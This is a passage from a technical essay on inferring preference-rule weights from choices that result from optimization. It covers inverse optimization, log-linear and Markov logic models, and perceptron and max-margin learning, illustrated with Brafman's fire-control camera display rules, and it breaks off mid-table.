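# Learning preference rules from choices that result from optimization

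## What a choice tells an observer

A preference rule consists of a condition and the value a person gives to some feature when that condition holds, such as "If the main course is steak, red wine is worth 4." Software can use a set of these rules to pick a meal, a train or a screen layout for someone. Writing the rules by hand is awkward because few people think about their tastes in numbers. Brafman and Domshlak observe in *Preference Handling* that people commonly say "I like vanilla" but don't commonly put a dollar value on it. The alternative is to infer the rules from choices the person has already made.

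Several fields study this problem. Economists call it revealed preference, which *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026) describes as inferring preferences from observed choices instead of taking them as given. Operations researchers call it inverse optimization. Machine learning researchers call it reward learning, and their data are often long sequences of actions. All three fields have to decide what it means when a person chooses one option over another.

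### The forward problem and the inverse problem

An *outcome* assigns a value to every feature that a person can choose. If a restaurant meal has ten yes/no features, such as whether it includes bread or wine, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 outcomes. The *feasible set* contains the outcomes that were available when the person chose. If the kitchen runs out of bread, the feasible set shrinks, but the diner's tastes do not change. A *value function* V gives each outcome a number so that V(a) ≥ V(b) exactly when the person likes a at least as much as b.

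A *best choice* is an observed outcome that the observer assumes is the most preferred in its feasible set. Ties are allowed. Lecture slides from Columbia University, for example, define the chosen things as those at least as good as everything else on offer. The theory starts from this assumption, which is strong because people also choose out of habit or misread their options.

The forward problem takes a value function and a feasible set and asks for the best outcome. This is ordinary optimization. The inverse problem takes the chosen outcome and the feasible set and asks which value functions would have made that outcome the best. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, a survey of the subject, state both in terms of minimizing a cost; for values one flips the sign. A value function V then counts as an answer to the inverse problem when

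V(chosen outcome) ≥ V(x) for every x in the feasible set.

Each rival outcome contributes one inequality. The forward problem usually has a single answer, but the inverse problem usually has infinitely many. One is the trivial function that gives every outcome the value 0, which satisfies all the inequalities whatever the person picked. Methods for the inverse problem therefore exclude that function and use another criterion to choose among the rest. According to Chan and colleagues, a common criterion is closeness to an estimate the observer already had.

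Real records of choices can also be inconsistent. Suppose a diner picks soup over steak one evening and steak over soup the next. Both choices can be best only if the diner values the two exactly equally. The method Chan and colleagues call data-driven inverse optimization drops the requirement of a perfect fit and looks for values under which the observed choices fall short of the best by as little as possible.

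### Best choice or random draw

A diner orders soup on Monday, when the kitchen has only soup left. On Tuesday the menu also has steak, and she orders soup again.

An observer could treat the orders in this record as random draws from some distribution. Soup came up in both draws, which is weak evidence that it is a frequent outcome. Under this reading, both evenings count equally and the menu is ignored.

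On the other reading, each order is a best choice. If we ignore the option of going hungry, the diner had no alternative on Monday, so every value function is compatible with that order and the observer learns nothing about her tastes from it. On Tuesday, her only alternative to the soup was steak, so the observer learns that V(soup) ≥ V(steak). The observer could not infer this from the list of orders alone, because the list omits the steak she passed over.

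The two readings can also contradict each other. Suppose another diner orders dinner on ten evenings. On seven of them the kitchen has run out of steak and he orders soup. On the other three both dishes are available and he orders steak. Soup makes up 70% of his orders, yet he has chosen steak every time he could. The 70% is a sensible forecast of how often he will order soup if the supply problems continue, but a poor guide to what he will order once the kitchen fixes them.

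Small children seem to grasp some of this. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, discuss an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs out of a box of toys. Depending on the child, the box held only red discs, or the discs made up half or 18% of it and the rest were blue plastic flowers. Each child then picked which of three toys the squirrel liked, and repeated the exercise with different objects. When the box held only the puppet's toy, children picked that toy 0.96 times out of two on average, which does not differ significantly from chance. They picked it 1.29 times when it made up half of the box and 1.67 times when it made up 18%. The puppet took five discs in every version, so the number it took cannot explain the difference.

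The half-red box persuaded the children less than the box with few red discs. On the strict best-choice reading, both boxes should have persuaded them equally, because a single blue flower in the box is enough to make taking a red disc a choice. Lucas and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which choosers sometimes err at random.

### Counting the comparisons

A *comparison* is an observation that a person preferred one outcome to one other. If all 1,024 meals are available and the diner picks the one she likes best, her choice implies 1,023 comparisons, one for each meal she turned down. If her order is instead treated as a random draw, it counts as only one observation.

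A best choice is very informative in one respect, because it settles 1,023 comparisons at once, but all of them involve the chosen meal. There are 523,776 pairs of meals altogether, so the choice settles about 0.2% of them and leaves the order among the other 1,023 meals completely open. If the favourite is unavailable tomorrow, the observer can't tell which meal would be chosen instead.

The comparisons also overlap. Suppose that V is a sum, with a separate value for each feature. Then, for each of the ten features, the chosen setting is worth at least as much as the other one. The remaining 1,013 comparisons follow from these ten inequalities by addition.

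The meaning of the inequalities depends on the feasible set. Suppose the ten features are ten dishes and the diner can afford at most three. There are now 176 affordable meals, so a best choice implies 175 comparisons. If she orders three dishes and leaves out the cheese, her choice shows only that cheese is worth no more to her than any of the three she ordered. She may still like it very much, whereas without the limit, leaving it out would have shown that it adds nothing to her meal.

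With thirty features there are more than a billion comparisons, too many to list in practice. Linear problems have a shortcut. Suppose the diner can order any amount of soup and bread, up to one full helping of each, and that a full helping is worth *s* for soup and *b* for bread. She has infinitely many possible orders, and she takes a full helping of both. That order is at least as good as every other exactly when *s* and *b* are both at least zero, so two conditions, one for each limit she reached, replace an infinite list of comparisons. Chan and colleagues describe the general version, in which a linear inverse problem itself becomes a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

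In this example, repeating the same order tells the observer nothing new. If the pair (*s*, *b*) is drawn as a direction on a sheet of paper, the full order is compatible with a quarter of all directions, and it remains compatible with the same quarter if she places it every day for a year. Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026), in *Pooled Inverse Optimization*, prove for linear problems in general that when the best choice is unique, the objectives that explain it form a cone of full dimension, and further observations of the same decision cannot shrink the cone. A change in the feasible set can shrink it. If the waiter announces that soup and bread together must not exceed one helping, and she takes all soup, then *s* is at least as large as *b*, which rules out half of the remaining directions.

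Repeated observations of an optimized choice help only when the records are noisy, as food diaries are, because more records then help to establish what the decision was. In the method of Ahmadi and colleagues, the bound on the average error falls with the square root of the number of records, so four times as many records halve it. The extra records don't help the observer tell which of the objectives compatible with the decision produced it. With random draws, by contrast, the observer wants to estimate frequencies and can learn them only through repetition.

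### The log-linear model

The standard machinery for the random-draw reading is the *log-linear model*. Describe each outcome x by feature counts f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on (a yes/no feature has a count of 1 or 0), and give each feature a weight w. The probability of an outcome is then

P(x) = exp(w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + …) / Z,

where Z, the *normalizing sum*, adds up the same exponential over all outcomes, so that the probabilities total one. Taking logarithms gives the model its name: the log-probability of x is a weighted sum of its feature counts minus the constant log Z.

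Learning means choosing the weights that make the observed data most probable. The average log-probability of the observations, or log-likelihood, is

L(w) = average over the data of (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …) − log Z(w).

To see which way to move a weight wⱼ, differentiate. The first part contributes the average count of feature j in the data. The derivative of log Z is the derivative of Z divided by Z, which is the sum over all outcomes of fⱼ(x) exp(w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + …), divided by Z. But the exponential divided by Z is just P(x), so the second part is the average count of feature j under the model's own probabilities. Lecture slides from MIT and the University of Edinburgh both arrive at the same result:

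∂L/∂wⱼ = observed average of fⱼ − average of fⱼ that the model expects.

Learning raises a feature's weight when its average in the data is above the model's predicted average, lowers the weight when it is below, and stops when the two averages agree. Suppose the only feature in the example of the diner with the unreliable kitchen is "soup". At weight 0, the model predicts soup on half of the evenings. Soup appears in the data on 70% of them, so the gradient is 0.2 and the weight rises until it reaches log(7/3), or about 0.85. The learned weight for soup is positive even though the diner prefers steak.

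One can repair this by taking the normalizing sum over each evening's menu instead of over all outcomes. The model then gives soup probability 1 on the soup-only evenings, so observed and expected counts cancel and those evenings drop out of the gradient, as they should. The three steak evenings create a different problem. At any finite weight, the model gives soup some probability on those evenings, but soup is never chosen, so the gradient keeps pushing the weight down and the likelihood has no maximum. This happens because a model of random draws needs some randomness in the data, and the choices of someone who always takes the best option have none.

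The normalizing sum also takes up most of the computing time. *Fast Amortized Inference and Learning in Log-linear Models* (2017) speeds up the calculation for outcome sets that are large but still possible to list. It excludes models in which the number of outcomes grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Learning to Predict Combinatorial Structures* (2009) approximates the gradient by sampling. The best-choice reading replaces the sum with a maximum, which is sometimes easier to compute.

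Despite these differences, the two readings share a lot of mathematics. Brafman and Domshlak point out that the logarithm of a probability looks much like an additive value function, and that finding the best outcome under a value function is the same computation as finding the most probable outcome under a probability model. The weighted sum of features can be identical in both readings, but they differ in how the data inform the weights.

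### Scale and constant

If V explains every choice a person has made, so does 2V + 7, because doubling both sides of an inequality and adding 7 to each leaves it true. The same holds for any positive multiplier and any added constant, however many choices the person makes from however many menus. As with temperature, the zero point and the size of the unit have to be chosen, because no amount of data can determine them. A quantity is *identifiable* if enough data of a given kind can determine it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that for several kinds of data, including expert demonstrations, the function behind the behaviour is only partly identifiable, even with infinite data.

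Choices don't determine the scale of a person's values or a constant added to all of them, and they often leave more undetermined. Suppose one diner values bread at 2, soup at 3 and steak at 4, and a second differs only in valuing steak at 300. If they only ever choose single dishes, they will order the same thing from every menu, because those choices depend only on how they rank the dishes. A menu with a trade-off can tell them apart. Offered either steak alone or soup with bread, the first diner takes the soup and bread (worth 5, supposing that values add up) and the second takes the steak. With enough trade-offs of this kind, an observer can narrow down the ratios between differences in value.

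Choice frequencies seem to be more informative. Adding the same constant to every outcome's weighted sum still changes nothing, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are normalized, but doubling the weights changes odds of 7 to 3 into 49 to 9, which an observer could detect. The observer can recover the scale of the weights only relative to an assumed amount of randomness. The course notes *Static Discrete Choice Models* explain that choice probabilities depend on how values compare with the random errors, so multiplying both by the same number leaves the probabilities unchanged.

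How much this ambiguity matters depends on how the values will be used. Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity does no harm when all the compatible functions lead to the same result in the application. Software that picks the best outcome from a menu will pick the same one whatever the scale and the constant. Ambiguity about how the person ranks the outcomes they passed over does matter, because sooner or later their favourite will be missing from the menu and the software will have to choose among the others.

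In *Relational Preference Rules for Control* (2008), Brafman proposed a language for writing preference rules. Brafman predicted that learning these rules would require different algorithms from those used for probabilistic models, because user choices are "the outcome of an optimization process". Work on interview timetables, pizza orders, shopping baskets and taxi routes makes it possible to test that prediction.

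## A fire control room: rules written by hand and the problem of learning them

Brafman designed the rule language for the control room of a big-city fire department. In the scenario, every firefighter wears a helmet camera, more cameras cover the city, and sensors on firefighters and in buildings measure heat, smoke and hazardous materials. The person directing the crews can call up thousands of streams, along with street maps, building plans and the status of every fire engine, which is more than anyone can follow. Brafman thought software would probably not be able to combine all this information into a single picture in the foreseeable future, and proposed a more modest program that chooses which streams to show and updates the selection within seconds when the situation changes.

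Ordinary if-then rules work poorly here. The rule "if a firefighter is at a fire, show that firefighter's camera" could put forty videos on a screen with room for six, with no way to choose among them. A preference rule assigns a value to showing the camera instead of requiring it. The software then looks for the display with the highest total value that fits on the screen.

The set of objects also changes as fires break out and die down and crews arrive and leave, so the designer knows in advance which kinds of objects there will be but not how many. A value function over a fixed list of features would need revising with every new fire. In the 2011 journal version of the work, Brafman points out that people often have more generic preferences. They know how much they want to see a camera at a fire, however many cameras and fires there are.

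### From rules to a value function

Objects in Brafman's language belong to classes, such as firefighter or fire, and have attributes, such as a location. Brafman calls an attribute controllable if the software can set it, such as whether a camera's video is on the screen. The software cannot set others, such as where a fire is burning. An outcome is a setting for every controllable attribute, which here means a display.

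A rule looks like this:

firefighter(x) ∧ fire(y) ∧ x.location = y.location → x.camera.display: (on, 4), (off, 0)

The part before the arrow is the condition that x is a firefighter, y is a fire, and both are in the same place. The part after the arrow, which Brafman calls the head, contains one controllable attribute and a weight for each of its settings. Showing the camera has weight 4 and leaving it off has weight 0. We will call the whole rule the coverage rule.

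The head of a rule has to be something the software controls. A designer who wants to see what commanders see might write "if x's camera is on, x should have a high rank", but this rule is not allowed in the language because display software cannot change anyone's rank. The designer can instead write "if x has a high rank, showing x's camera has some extra value".

Before the software can evaluate a display, it replaces the variables in each rule with particular objects in every possible way, which produces ground rules. Suppose Alice is the only firefighter and nothing is burning. The coverage rule has no ground rules, because there is no fire to put in place of y. When a fire breaks out, the coverage rule has one ground rule, and when Bob joins the crew it has two, without the designer having to change anything.

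The value of a display is a sum over ground rules:

V(display) = sum, over the ground rules whose condition holds, of the weight that the rule lists for the display's setting of the head.

A ground rule contributes 0 if its condition fails or if it lists no weight for that setting. With Alice and Bob both at the fire, the coverage rule makes one camera worth 4 and two cameras worth 8. Because the weights are numbers, several rules can apply to the same camera and the software adds up their weights. It could not add up the rankings in a CP-net, an earlier graphical notation for conditional preferences.

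### Two cameras at one fire

The software can easily add weights, but the designer has to foresee the totals. Brafman wanted a second camera at the same location to add no value, but the coverage rule makes it worth another 4, so Brafman added a redundancy rule. Under this rule, showing y's camera has weight −4 if x and y are different firefighters at the same fire and x's camera is on.

If both cameras are on, the redundancy rule subtracts 4 twice, not once, because it has two ground rules for Alice and Bob, one with Alice as x and Bob as y and one with the two swapped. The display therefore loses 8, and two cameras are worth 8 − 8 = 0, the same as none.

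Write w₁ for the weight in the coverage rule and w₃ for the weight in the redundancy rule, which are rules 1 and 3 in Brafman's numbering. A display of n cameras at one fire contains n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so it is worth n·w₁ + n(n − 1)·w₃. For the second camera to add nothing, 2w₁ + 2w₃ has to equal w₁, which means that w₃ should be −2 when w₁ is 4. This repairs the case of two cameras but not larger ones:

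| Cameras shown | Ordered pairs | Value if w₃ = −4 | Value if w₃ = −2 | Value if extra cameras add nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | −12 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | −32 | −8 | 4 |

No single value of w₃ produces the last column. The designer could add a rule that gives each ordered triple a weight of 2/3, which would bring the value of three cameras back up to 4 but would also make four cameras worth 8.

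If these two rules are the only ones, the mistake does little harm, because showing one camera is a best display with either weight. The mistake matters once other rules are added. Suppose showing a commander's camera is worth an extra 3, and Alice and Bob are both commanders. One camera is now worth 7. Both together are worth 10 if w₃ is −2 but only 6 with the published weight of −4, so the published weight would make the software show one camera and leave one slot of a two-slot screen empty.

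The same paper contains another inconsistency. One of its rules gives a value of 10 to showing the oxygen level of a firefighter in an area with a lot of carbon dioxide, and 0 to not showing it. In the ground rule for Alice, the value of not showing it is −10. Suppose the oxygen reading takes up as much of the screen as three cameras at three separate fires, which are together worth 12. Under the first rule, showing the reading adds only 10, so the software will show the cameras. Under the ground rule, it adds 20, so the software will show the reading.

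The inventor of the language wrote these small examples, and a real control room would need many more rules. *Learning Structured Prediction Models* (Taskar, Chatalbashev and colleagues, 2005) describes setting weights by hand as difficult and slow in a related problem, assigning reviewers to papers.

### Finding the best display

Once the rules are in place, the software has to solve the forward problem. Each additional camera doubles the number of possible displays, so twenty firefighters at one fire allow 2²⁰, or about a million. *Lifted Optimization for Relational Preference Rules* (Brafman and Engel, 2009) presents a method that works without listing the ground rules, because the value of a display usually depends on how many objects have each setting and not on which objects they are. With the coverage and redundancy rules, any display of k cameras is worth k·w₁ + k(k − 1)·w₃, whoever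 is wearing them, so the software has to compare only 21 numbers, one for each k from 0 to 20.

Objects with several attributes need one count for each combination of settings, so ten yes/no attributes would need 1,024 counts. Brafman and Engel need fewer counts because they count only the objects that meet a condition in some rule. The same firefighter can meet the conditions of several rules, so they correct for double counting with the inclusion–exclusion formula from set theory.

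They also suggest doing most of the computation in advance. The software would compute what proportion of each class should have each setting, then multiply by the actual number of objects and round. No display can have a higher value than the unrounded solution, so the difference between the unrounded and rounded values is the most that rounding can have lost. This method doesn't suit the camera rules well. With the published weights, the best number of cameras is one however many firefighters are present, so the best proportion is a half for a crew of two and a tenth for a crew of ten.

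Brafman's team lacked the resources to try the rules in a real control room, so they emulated one by recording matches of Unreal Tournament, a multiplayer shooting game, and treating the recordings as camera streams. In 2008 they were still implementing their first two optimization algorithms and planned user studies to evaluate how well the software selected streams. The 2011 version describes a prototype they had developed "to illustrate and study" the rules. *Real-time information selection for command & control display via relational preference rules*, an undated sheet promoting the technology for Ben-Gurion University, describes a tool that also fetches relevant information from databases, but promotional material is weak evidence of how well the tool worked.

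In this approach the designer supplies the weights. Brafman was pessimistic about learning a designer's preferences automatically. An online shop can learn about one customer from the behaviour of many others, but there is no comparable group of users for the designer of a control room. However, an operator who arranges the screen by hand leaves a record of choices that could be another source of data.

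### What an operator's display reveals

Suppose the two camera rules describe an operator's preferences correctly, but w₁ and w₃ are unknown. Alice and Bob are at a fire, and the screen has two slots. The operator can show neither camera, only Alice's, only Bob's, or both, and these displays are worth 0, w₁, w₁ and 2w₁ + 2w₃ respectively. She shows only Alice's.

If this is a best choice, and the operator isn't indifferent about how many cameras to show, two inequalities follow. One camera is better than none, so w₁ > 0. One is also better than two, so w₁ > 2w₁ + 2w₃, which simplifies to w₁ + 2w₃ < 0. The published weights satisfy both. With the repaired weights, w₁ = 4 and w₃ = −2, w₁ + 2w₃ is zero, so showing both cameras would have been just as good.

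The inequalities allow a wide range of weights. If w₁ is 4, then −3, −4 and −400 are all possible values of w₃. Seeing the same choice again doesn't narrow the range, but a different operator at a bigger fire could reveal more. Suppose ten firefighters are present, the screen has plenty of room, and the operator shows exactly five cameras. The fifth camera adds w₁ + 8w₃, which can't be negative or she would have stopped at four. A sixth would add w₁ + 10w₃, which can't be positive. So w₃ lies between −w₁/8 and −w₁/10. If an operator always stops at one camera, her choices set only an upper limit on w₃.

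Suppose instead that the screen in the Alice and Bob example has only one slot, and the operator again shows Alice's camera. Her choice still implies that w₁ > 0, but it implies nothing about w₃, because the screen cannot show two cameras at once. She may find a second video distracting, or she may want one and have no room for it.

### A screen limit mistaken for a taste

Suppose a log contains 100 displays from the one-slot screen. Alice and Bob were at a fire every time, and every display shows exactly one of their cameras. A programmer fits a log-linear model to the log, with the number of cameras and the number of ordered pairs as features. The log doesn't include the slot limit, so the model's normalizing sum runs over all four possible displays, including the one with both cameras.

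The average number of pairs in the log is 0. The model's expected number is twice its probability of showing both cameras, which is above 0 for any finite weights. The gradient for w₃ is the first number minus the second, so it is always negative and learning pushes w₃ towards minus infinity. The programmer would wrongly conclude that the operator strongly dislikes redundant video, when she just didn't have a second slot to show it in.

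The other weight, w₁, also grows without bound. The gradient for w₁ is the probability of showing neither camera minus the probability of showing both. These are equal when w₁ = −w₃, so that is the best w₁ for any given w₃, and w₁ rises as w₃ falls. The learned weights therefore approach a ratio of 1 to −1. By coincidence, Brafman's published weights have the same ratio, which might make the result look like a confirmation. But an operator with two slots who really preferred a single camera would produce the same log and the same weights.

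To correct the model, the programmer can restrict the normalizing sum to the three displays that fit on the screen. None of them contains a pair, so w₃ disappears from the likelihood, as it should. But w₁ still has no best value, for the same reason as in the example of the diner who always took the steak when he could. The gradient for w₁ is now 1/(1 + 2e^w₁), which is about 0.009 at w₁ = 4 and never reaches zero.

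Statisticians call this "separation". *Computationally efficient likelihood inference in exponential families* (2018) gives an example in which a predictor ranges from 10 to 90, and the response is always 0 when the predictor is 40 or less and always 1 when it is 60 or more. Making a logistic curve steeper can always improve its fit to such data, so no finite steepness is best. *Zero-Inflated Logistic Regression Models with Shared Design* (2026) credits this result for logistic regression to Silvapulle (1981) and to Albert and Anderson (1984).

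In log-linear models generally, the problem comes from outcomes that never occur in the data. Fienberg and Rinaldo (2012), in *Maximum likelihood estimation in log-linear models*, explain that certain patterns of zero counts leave the likelihood without a finite maximum, and that this is very likely when there are many possible outcomes and few observations of each. A log of best choices is an extreme case, since most displays never appear in it. They add that with almost any statistical software of the time, practitioners could detect the problem only by noticing that the algorithm was slow, unstable or failing to converge.

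The usual remedy is to penalize large weights. Subtracting w₁²/2 from the total log-likelihood gives a finite estimate, but that estimate is about 2.8 after 100 one-camera displays and about 6.6 after 10,000, even though the operator behaved the same way throughout. Her choices determine the weight's sign, but its size depends on the penalty and the length of the log. Fienberg and Rinaldo make a similar point about Bayesian methods, in which the prior must supply whatever information the data lack.

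Recording the wrong feasible set can do more damage than this. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) give the example of a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. An observer who assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger pack will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and high prices. To measure the effect of such mistakes, Freedman and colleagues simulated a person choosing the best available route across a grid with patches of lava, and a robot that was wrong about which routes were available. They compared this robot's later performance with that of a robot that knew the true set.

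For all five kinds of mistake tested, with 24 trials of each, the median loss was zero, because the robot usually ended up behaving as it would have without the mistake. When the robot's list contained all the available routes and some extra ones, the average loss was close to zero if the best route on the list was available, and 0.23 if it was not. When the best route on the list was unavailable and the list also left out some routes that the person did have, the average loss was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7. In the worst cases, the person chose the route that was the worst one on the robot's list, so the robot inferred the opposite of the person's preferences.

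A programmer who overlooks the slot limit wrongly assumes that the operator could have shown both cameras. The inference about w₃ is then wrong if she would have shown both, and has the right sign only by luck if she prefers one. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring toward a larger assumed set of options, but their evidence comes from small artificial grids and mostly from randomly generated sets of routes. In a control room the limits are systematic, and the log can include the size of the screen.

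### Brafman's conjecture

Brafman's prediction that learning the rules would "require algorithms different from those used for learning probabilistic models" is a single sentence in a list of questions for future work at the end of the 2008 paper. The paper offers no proof or experiment to support it. The camera example suggests three reasons, of unequal strength, why it could be true.

One is that people optimize over feasible sets that vary from one choice to the next. A model that ignores this variation treats the effects of limits as preferences, as happened with the one-slot screen. Restricting the normalizing sum to the available displays fixes this without a new algorithm, provided that someone recorded which displays were available. Probabilistic models in other fields already work this way. For example, in a model that matches the words of a sentence to those of its translation,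 the set of possible matchings depends on the two sentences.

Error-free choices are a more serious obstacle because they leave the likelihood with no maximum. Adding a penalty restores a maximum but makes the size of the weights arbitrary. The learner can instead look for weights that give the chosen outcome the largest *margin*, the amount by which its value exceeds that of the best alternative. Doubling all the weights doubles every margin, so the learner must first fix the overall size of the weights.

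For the operator who shows one camera on a two-slot screen, the relevant alternatives are the empty display and the display with both cameras. The margins over them are w₁ and −w₁ − 2w₃. If w₁² + w₃² is fixed, the smaller margin is largest when the two are equal, which happens at w₃ = −w₁. The log-linear model approaches the same 1 to −1 ratio. The margin method reaches it with finite weights, but it can't determine that −4 is closer to the operator's tastes than −3, because her choices don't contain that information.

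Handling the rejected rivals could also require a different algorithm. On a screen with room for twenty cameras, one best choice implies more than a million inequalities. Taskar and colleagues replace them with the single requirement that the chosen outcome beat its best rival. They also require a larger margin over rivals that differ from it in more features. The learner finds the best rival by solving a slightly altered version of the forward problem, so a fast optimizer like the one Brafman and Engel designed could help find it.

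In the paper's main illustration, a conference has to give each submission a fixed number of reviewers without overloading anyone. The learner infers from previous years' assignments how much weight to give each word that appears in both a reviewer's web page and a submission's abstract. This is close to learning preference rules from an operator's displays, although the paper's experiments predict chemical bonds in proteins. A log-linear model also includes rival assignments, but it sums over them, whereas the margin method searches for the best one.

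That difference can decide whether learning is feasible. In *Structured Prediction, Dual Extragradient and Bregman Projections*, Taskar, Lacoste-Julien and Jordan (2006) discuss matching problems, such as pairing the words of two sentences, for which efficient algorithms find the best outcome. Computing the normalizing sum for the same problems is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as a large class of counting problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Learning by margins is therefore practical in these cases, but exact maximum likelihood is not. Sampling methods can approximate the sum, but in 2006 nobody had shown them to be effective for this kind of learning.

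Whether preference rules benefit in the same way depends on the rules. With twenty interchangeable cameras at one fire, the sum is easy to compute because the counting trick works for it too. The sum has 21 terms, one for each possible number of cameras shown, and each is multiplied by the number of displays with that many cameras. With other rules, even the best display is hard to find. Taskar, Lacoste-Julien and Jordan describe an efficient method for choosing yes/no settings when linked features gain value by agreeing, but a redundancy rule with a negative weight makes them lose value by agreeing. If each camera overlaps with some of the others and the penalty for showing overlapping views is large, the software has to find the largest set of cameras with no overlap. This problem is NP-hard in general, and a margin learner would have to solve a version of it repeatedly.

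The sum is also equally hard to compute wherever the data come from, even if the operator picked her displays at random. Brafman had already translated preference rules into Markov logic, a language of weighted rules for probability models, so one can try ordinary probabilistic learning on them directly.

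## Learning rule weights with Markov logic

Markov logic gives each general statement a weight, so a counterexample only makes a state of affairs less probable, whereas in ordinary logic it would make the statement false. *Markov logic networks* (Richardson and Domingos, 2006) gives the example "friendless people smoke", with a weight of 2.3. Other things being equal, each friendless non-smoker makes a state of affairs about ten times less probable, because e^2.3 is about 10.

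A *possible world* settles every basic fact, such as whether Anna smokes and whether she and Bob are friends. Statements have ground versions, just as preference rules do. If nᵢ(x) is the number of ground versions of statement i that are true in world x, the probability of that world is

P(x) = exp(w₁n₁(x) + w₂n₂(x) + …) / Z.

Markov logic uses the same log-linear model, with counts of true ground statements as its features. A statement with infinite weight is a hard constraint, because a world that violates it has probability zero.

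### Preference rules as weighted statements

To bring preference rules closer to this form, Brafman and Engel replace each rule with one weighted statement for each setting of its head, and move the setting into the condition. The coverage rule for cameras at a fire becomes

firefighter(x) ∧ fire(y) ∧ x.location = y.location ∧ x.camera.display = on, with weight 4.

The statement for "off" has weight 0, so we can drop it. The redundancy rule becomes a statement, with weight −4, that two different firefighters are at the same fire and both their cameras are on. With one fire, the statement for "on" has as many true ground versions as there are cameras on the screen, and the redundancy statement has as many as there are ordered pairs of those cameras. The weighted sum in the exponent is therefore the value of the display. Since Z is the same for all displays, the best display is also the most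 probable world.

The model takes the facts outside the software's control as given and assigns probabilities only to the displays. Screen size can be a hard constraint.

The translation also adds probabilities that the preference rules did not contain. If Alice and Bob are at a fire and the screen has two slots, the weights 4 and −4 give each one-camera display a probability of 0.49 and the blank screen a probability of 0.009. The original rules don't specify how often an operator leaves the screen blank. A learner that fits probabilities is therefore partly fitting a quantity that best choices don't reveal.

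### From expected counts to the best display

The most direct way to learn the weights is to maximize the conditional likelihood, which is the probability of the observed display given the facts outside the software's control. As before, the gradient for each weight is the observed count minus the expected count under the model. Lowd and Domingos point out in *Efficient Weight Learning for Markov Logic Networks* that computing the expected counts exactly is intractable in general. One can instead estimate them from sampled worlds. For one such method, they found that five samples per step were enough, and that the extra accuracy from ten or a hundred wasn't worth the extra time.

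The *voted perceptron* avoids the average altogether. Collins devised it for models of sequences, and Singla and Domingos adapted it to Markov logic. It uses the counts in the single most probable world in place of the expected counts:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ + η × (count in the observed world − count in the model's best world),

where η is a step size. After many steps, the algorithm returns the average of all the weights it has passed through, which reduces overfitting.

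In the example of Alice and Bob's fire, the weights are 4 and −4, the screen has two slots and the step size is 1. The operator shows both cameras, so her display contains two cameras and two ordered pairs. The model's best display contains one camera and no pairs. The coverage weight w₁ therefore rises from 4 to 5, and the redundancy weight w₃ rises from −4 to −2. Under the new weights, one camera is worth 5 and both are worth 10 − 4 = 6, so the model's best display now matches the operator's.

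The exact likelihood gradient at the old weights is 1 for w₁ and 1.98 for w₃, so the two methods take almost the same first step. After that step, the perceptron's best display matches the operator's, so further copies of the same choice don't change the weights. The likelihood gradient is still 0.43 for w₁ and 0.85 for w₃, because the model gives some probability to the one-camera displays, which the operator never chooses. With only this choice in the log, the likelihood has no maximum, which is the separation problem from the previous section.

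Lowd and Domingos warn that the most probable world can be a poor substitute for the average, because a model may have many quite different worlds of high probability. This criticism matters if the data are random draws, but if they are best choices, the learner only has to make the chosen display rank first, so the most probable world is the relevant comparison. An algorithm designed as an approximation for probabilistic models therefore suits optimized choices better than the exact method does. Brafman was right that the two kinds of data call for different treatment, but in this case a suitable method already existed for probabilistic models.

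One weakness of the perceptron is that it stops at the first weights that work, which depend on where it started and may favour the chosen display only slightly.

### Requiring a margin

Huynh and Mooney (2009), in *Max-Margin Weight Learning for Markov Logic Networks*, look instead for weights that make the observed world win clearly. They start from the ratio between its probability and that of its closest rival. Both probabilities have the same normalizing sum, so Z cancels, and the logarithm of the ratio is the margin. Writing V for the weighted sum of counts, their learner solves this problem:

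minimize ½(w₁² + w₂² + …) + Cξ, with ξ ≥ 0,

subject to V(observed) − V(rival) ≥ Δ(rival) − ξ for every rival.

Here Δ is the number of basic facts on which the rival differs from the observed world, so the observed world must outscore a rival with many errors by a larger margin. The slack ξ is the amount by which the constraints may fall short, and C sets the penalty for it. Real data usually need some slack, because there may be no weights that satisfy every constraint. Keeping the weights small while fixing the required margins has the same effect as fixing the size of the weights and making the margins large.

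A problem of this form is a *structural support vector machine*. An ordinary support vector machine separates two groups of examples by the widest possible gap, and the structural version separates a correct structure, such as a complete display, from all the incorrect ones in the same way.

The learner starts with no constraints and adds them one at a time instead of listing them all. At each step, it searches for the rival with the highest V + Δ, which is the one that violates its constraint most. It adds that constraint, finds the best weights for the constraints collected so far, and searches again. It stops when no rival violates its constraint by more than a small tolerance.

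The operator showed both cameras, so the rival displays are the blank screen and the two with a single camera. With both weights at zero, the worst violator is the blank screen, which differs from her display in two settings. The learner adds the constraint 2w₁ + 2w₃ ≥ 2, and the smallest weights that satisfy it are w₁ = w₃ = 0.5. On the next search, the blank screen scores 0 + 2 = 2 and a single camera scores 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The operator's display scores 2, so no rival scores higher and the learner stops after one constraint.

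The margin method ended with w₃ = 0.5, which makes the second camera worth more than the first, whereas the perceptron's w₃ = −2 makes it worth less. The operator's choice is compatible with both. But at a fire with ten firefighters and plenty of screen space, a system using the perceptron's weights would show two cameras, while one using the margin method's weights would show all ten.

### Web pages and citations

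Huynh and Mooney tested their method on two datasets. WebKB contains 4,165 web pages from four university computer science departments, with 10,935 links between them. The task is to label each page with categories such as "course" or "student", using its words and the labels of linked pages. The model has 10,891 weighted statements. CiteSeer contains 1,563 bibliographic citations, which the software has to divide into author, title and venue. For each dataset, the software learned from three universities or research topics and made predictions about the fourth.

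The baseline was a fast likelihood learner by Lowd and Domingos. The score was F1, a kind of average of precision (the share of assigned labels that are correct) and recall (the share of correct labels that the software assigns).

| Weight learner | Method of prediction | Average F1 on WebKB |
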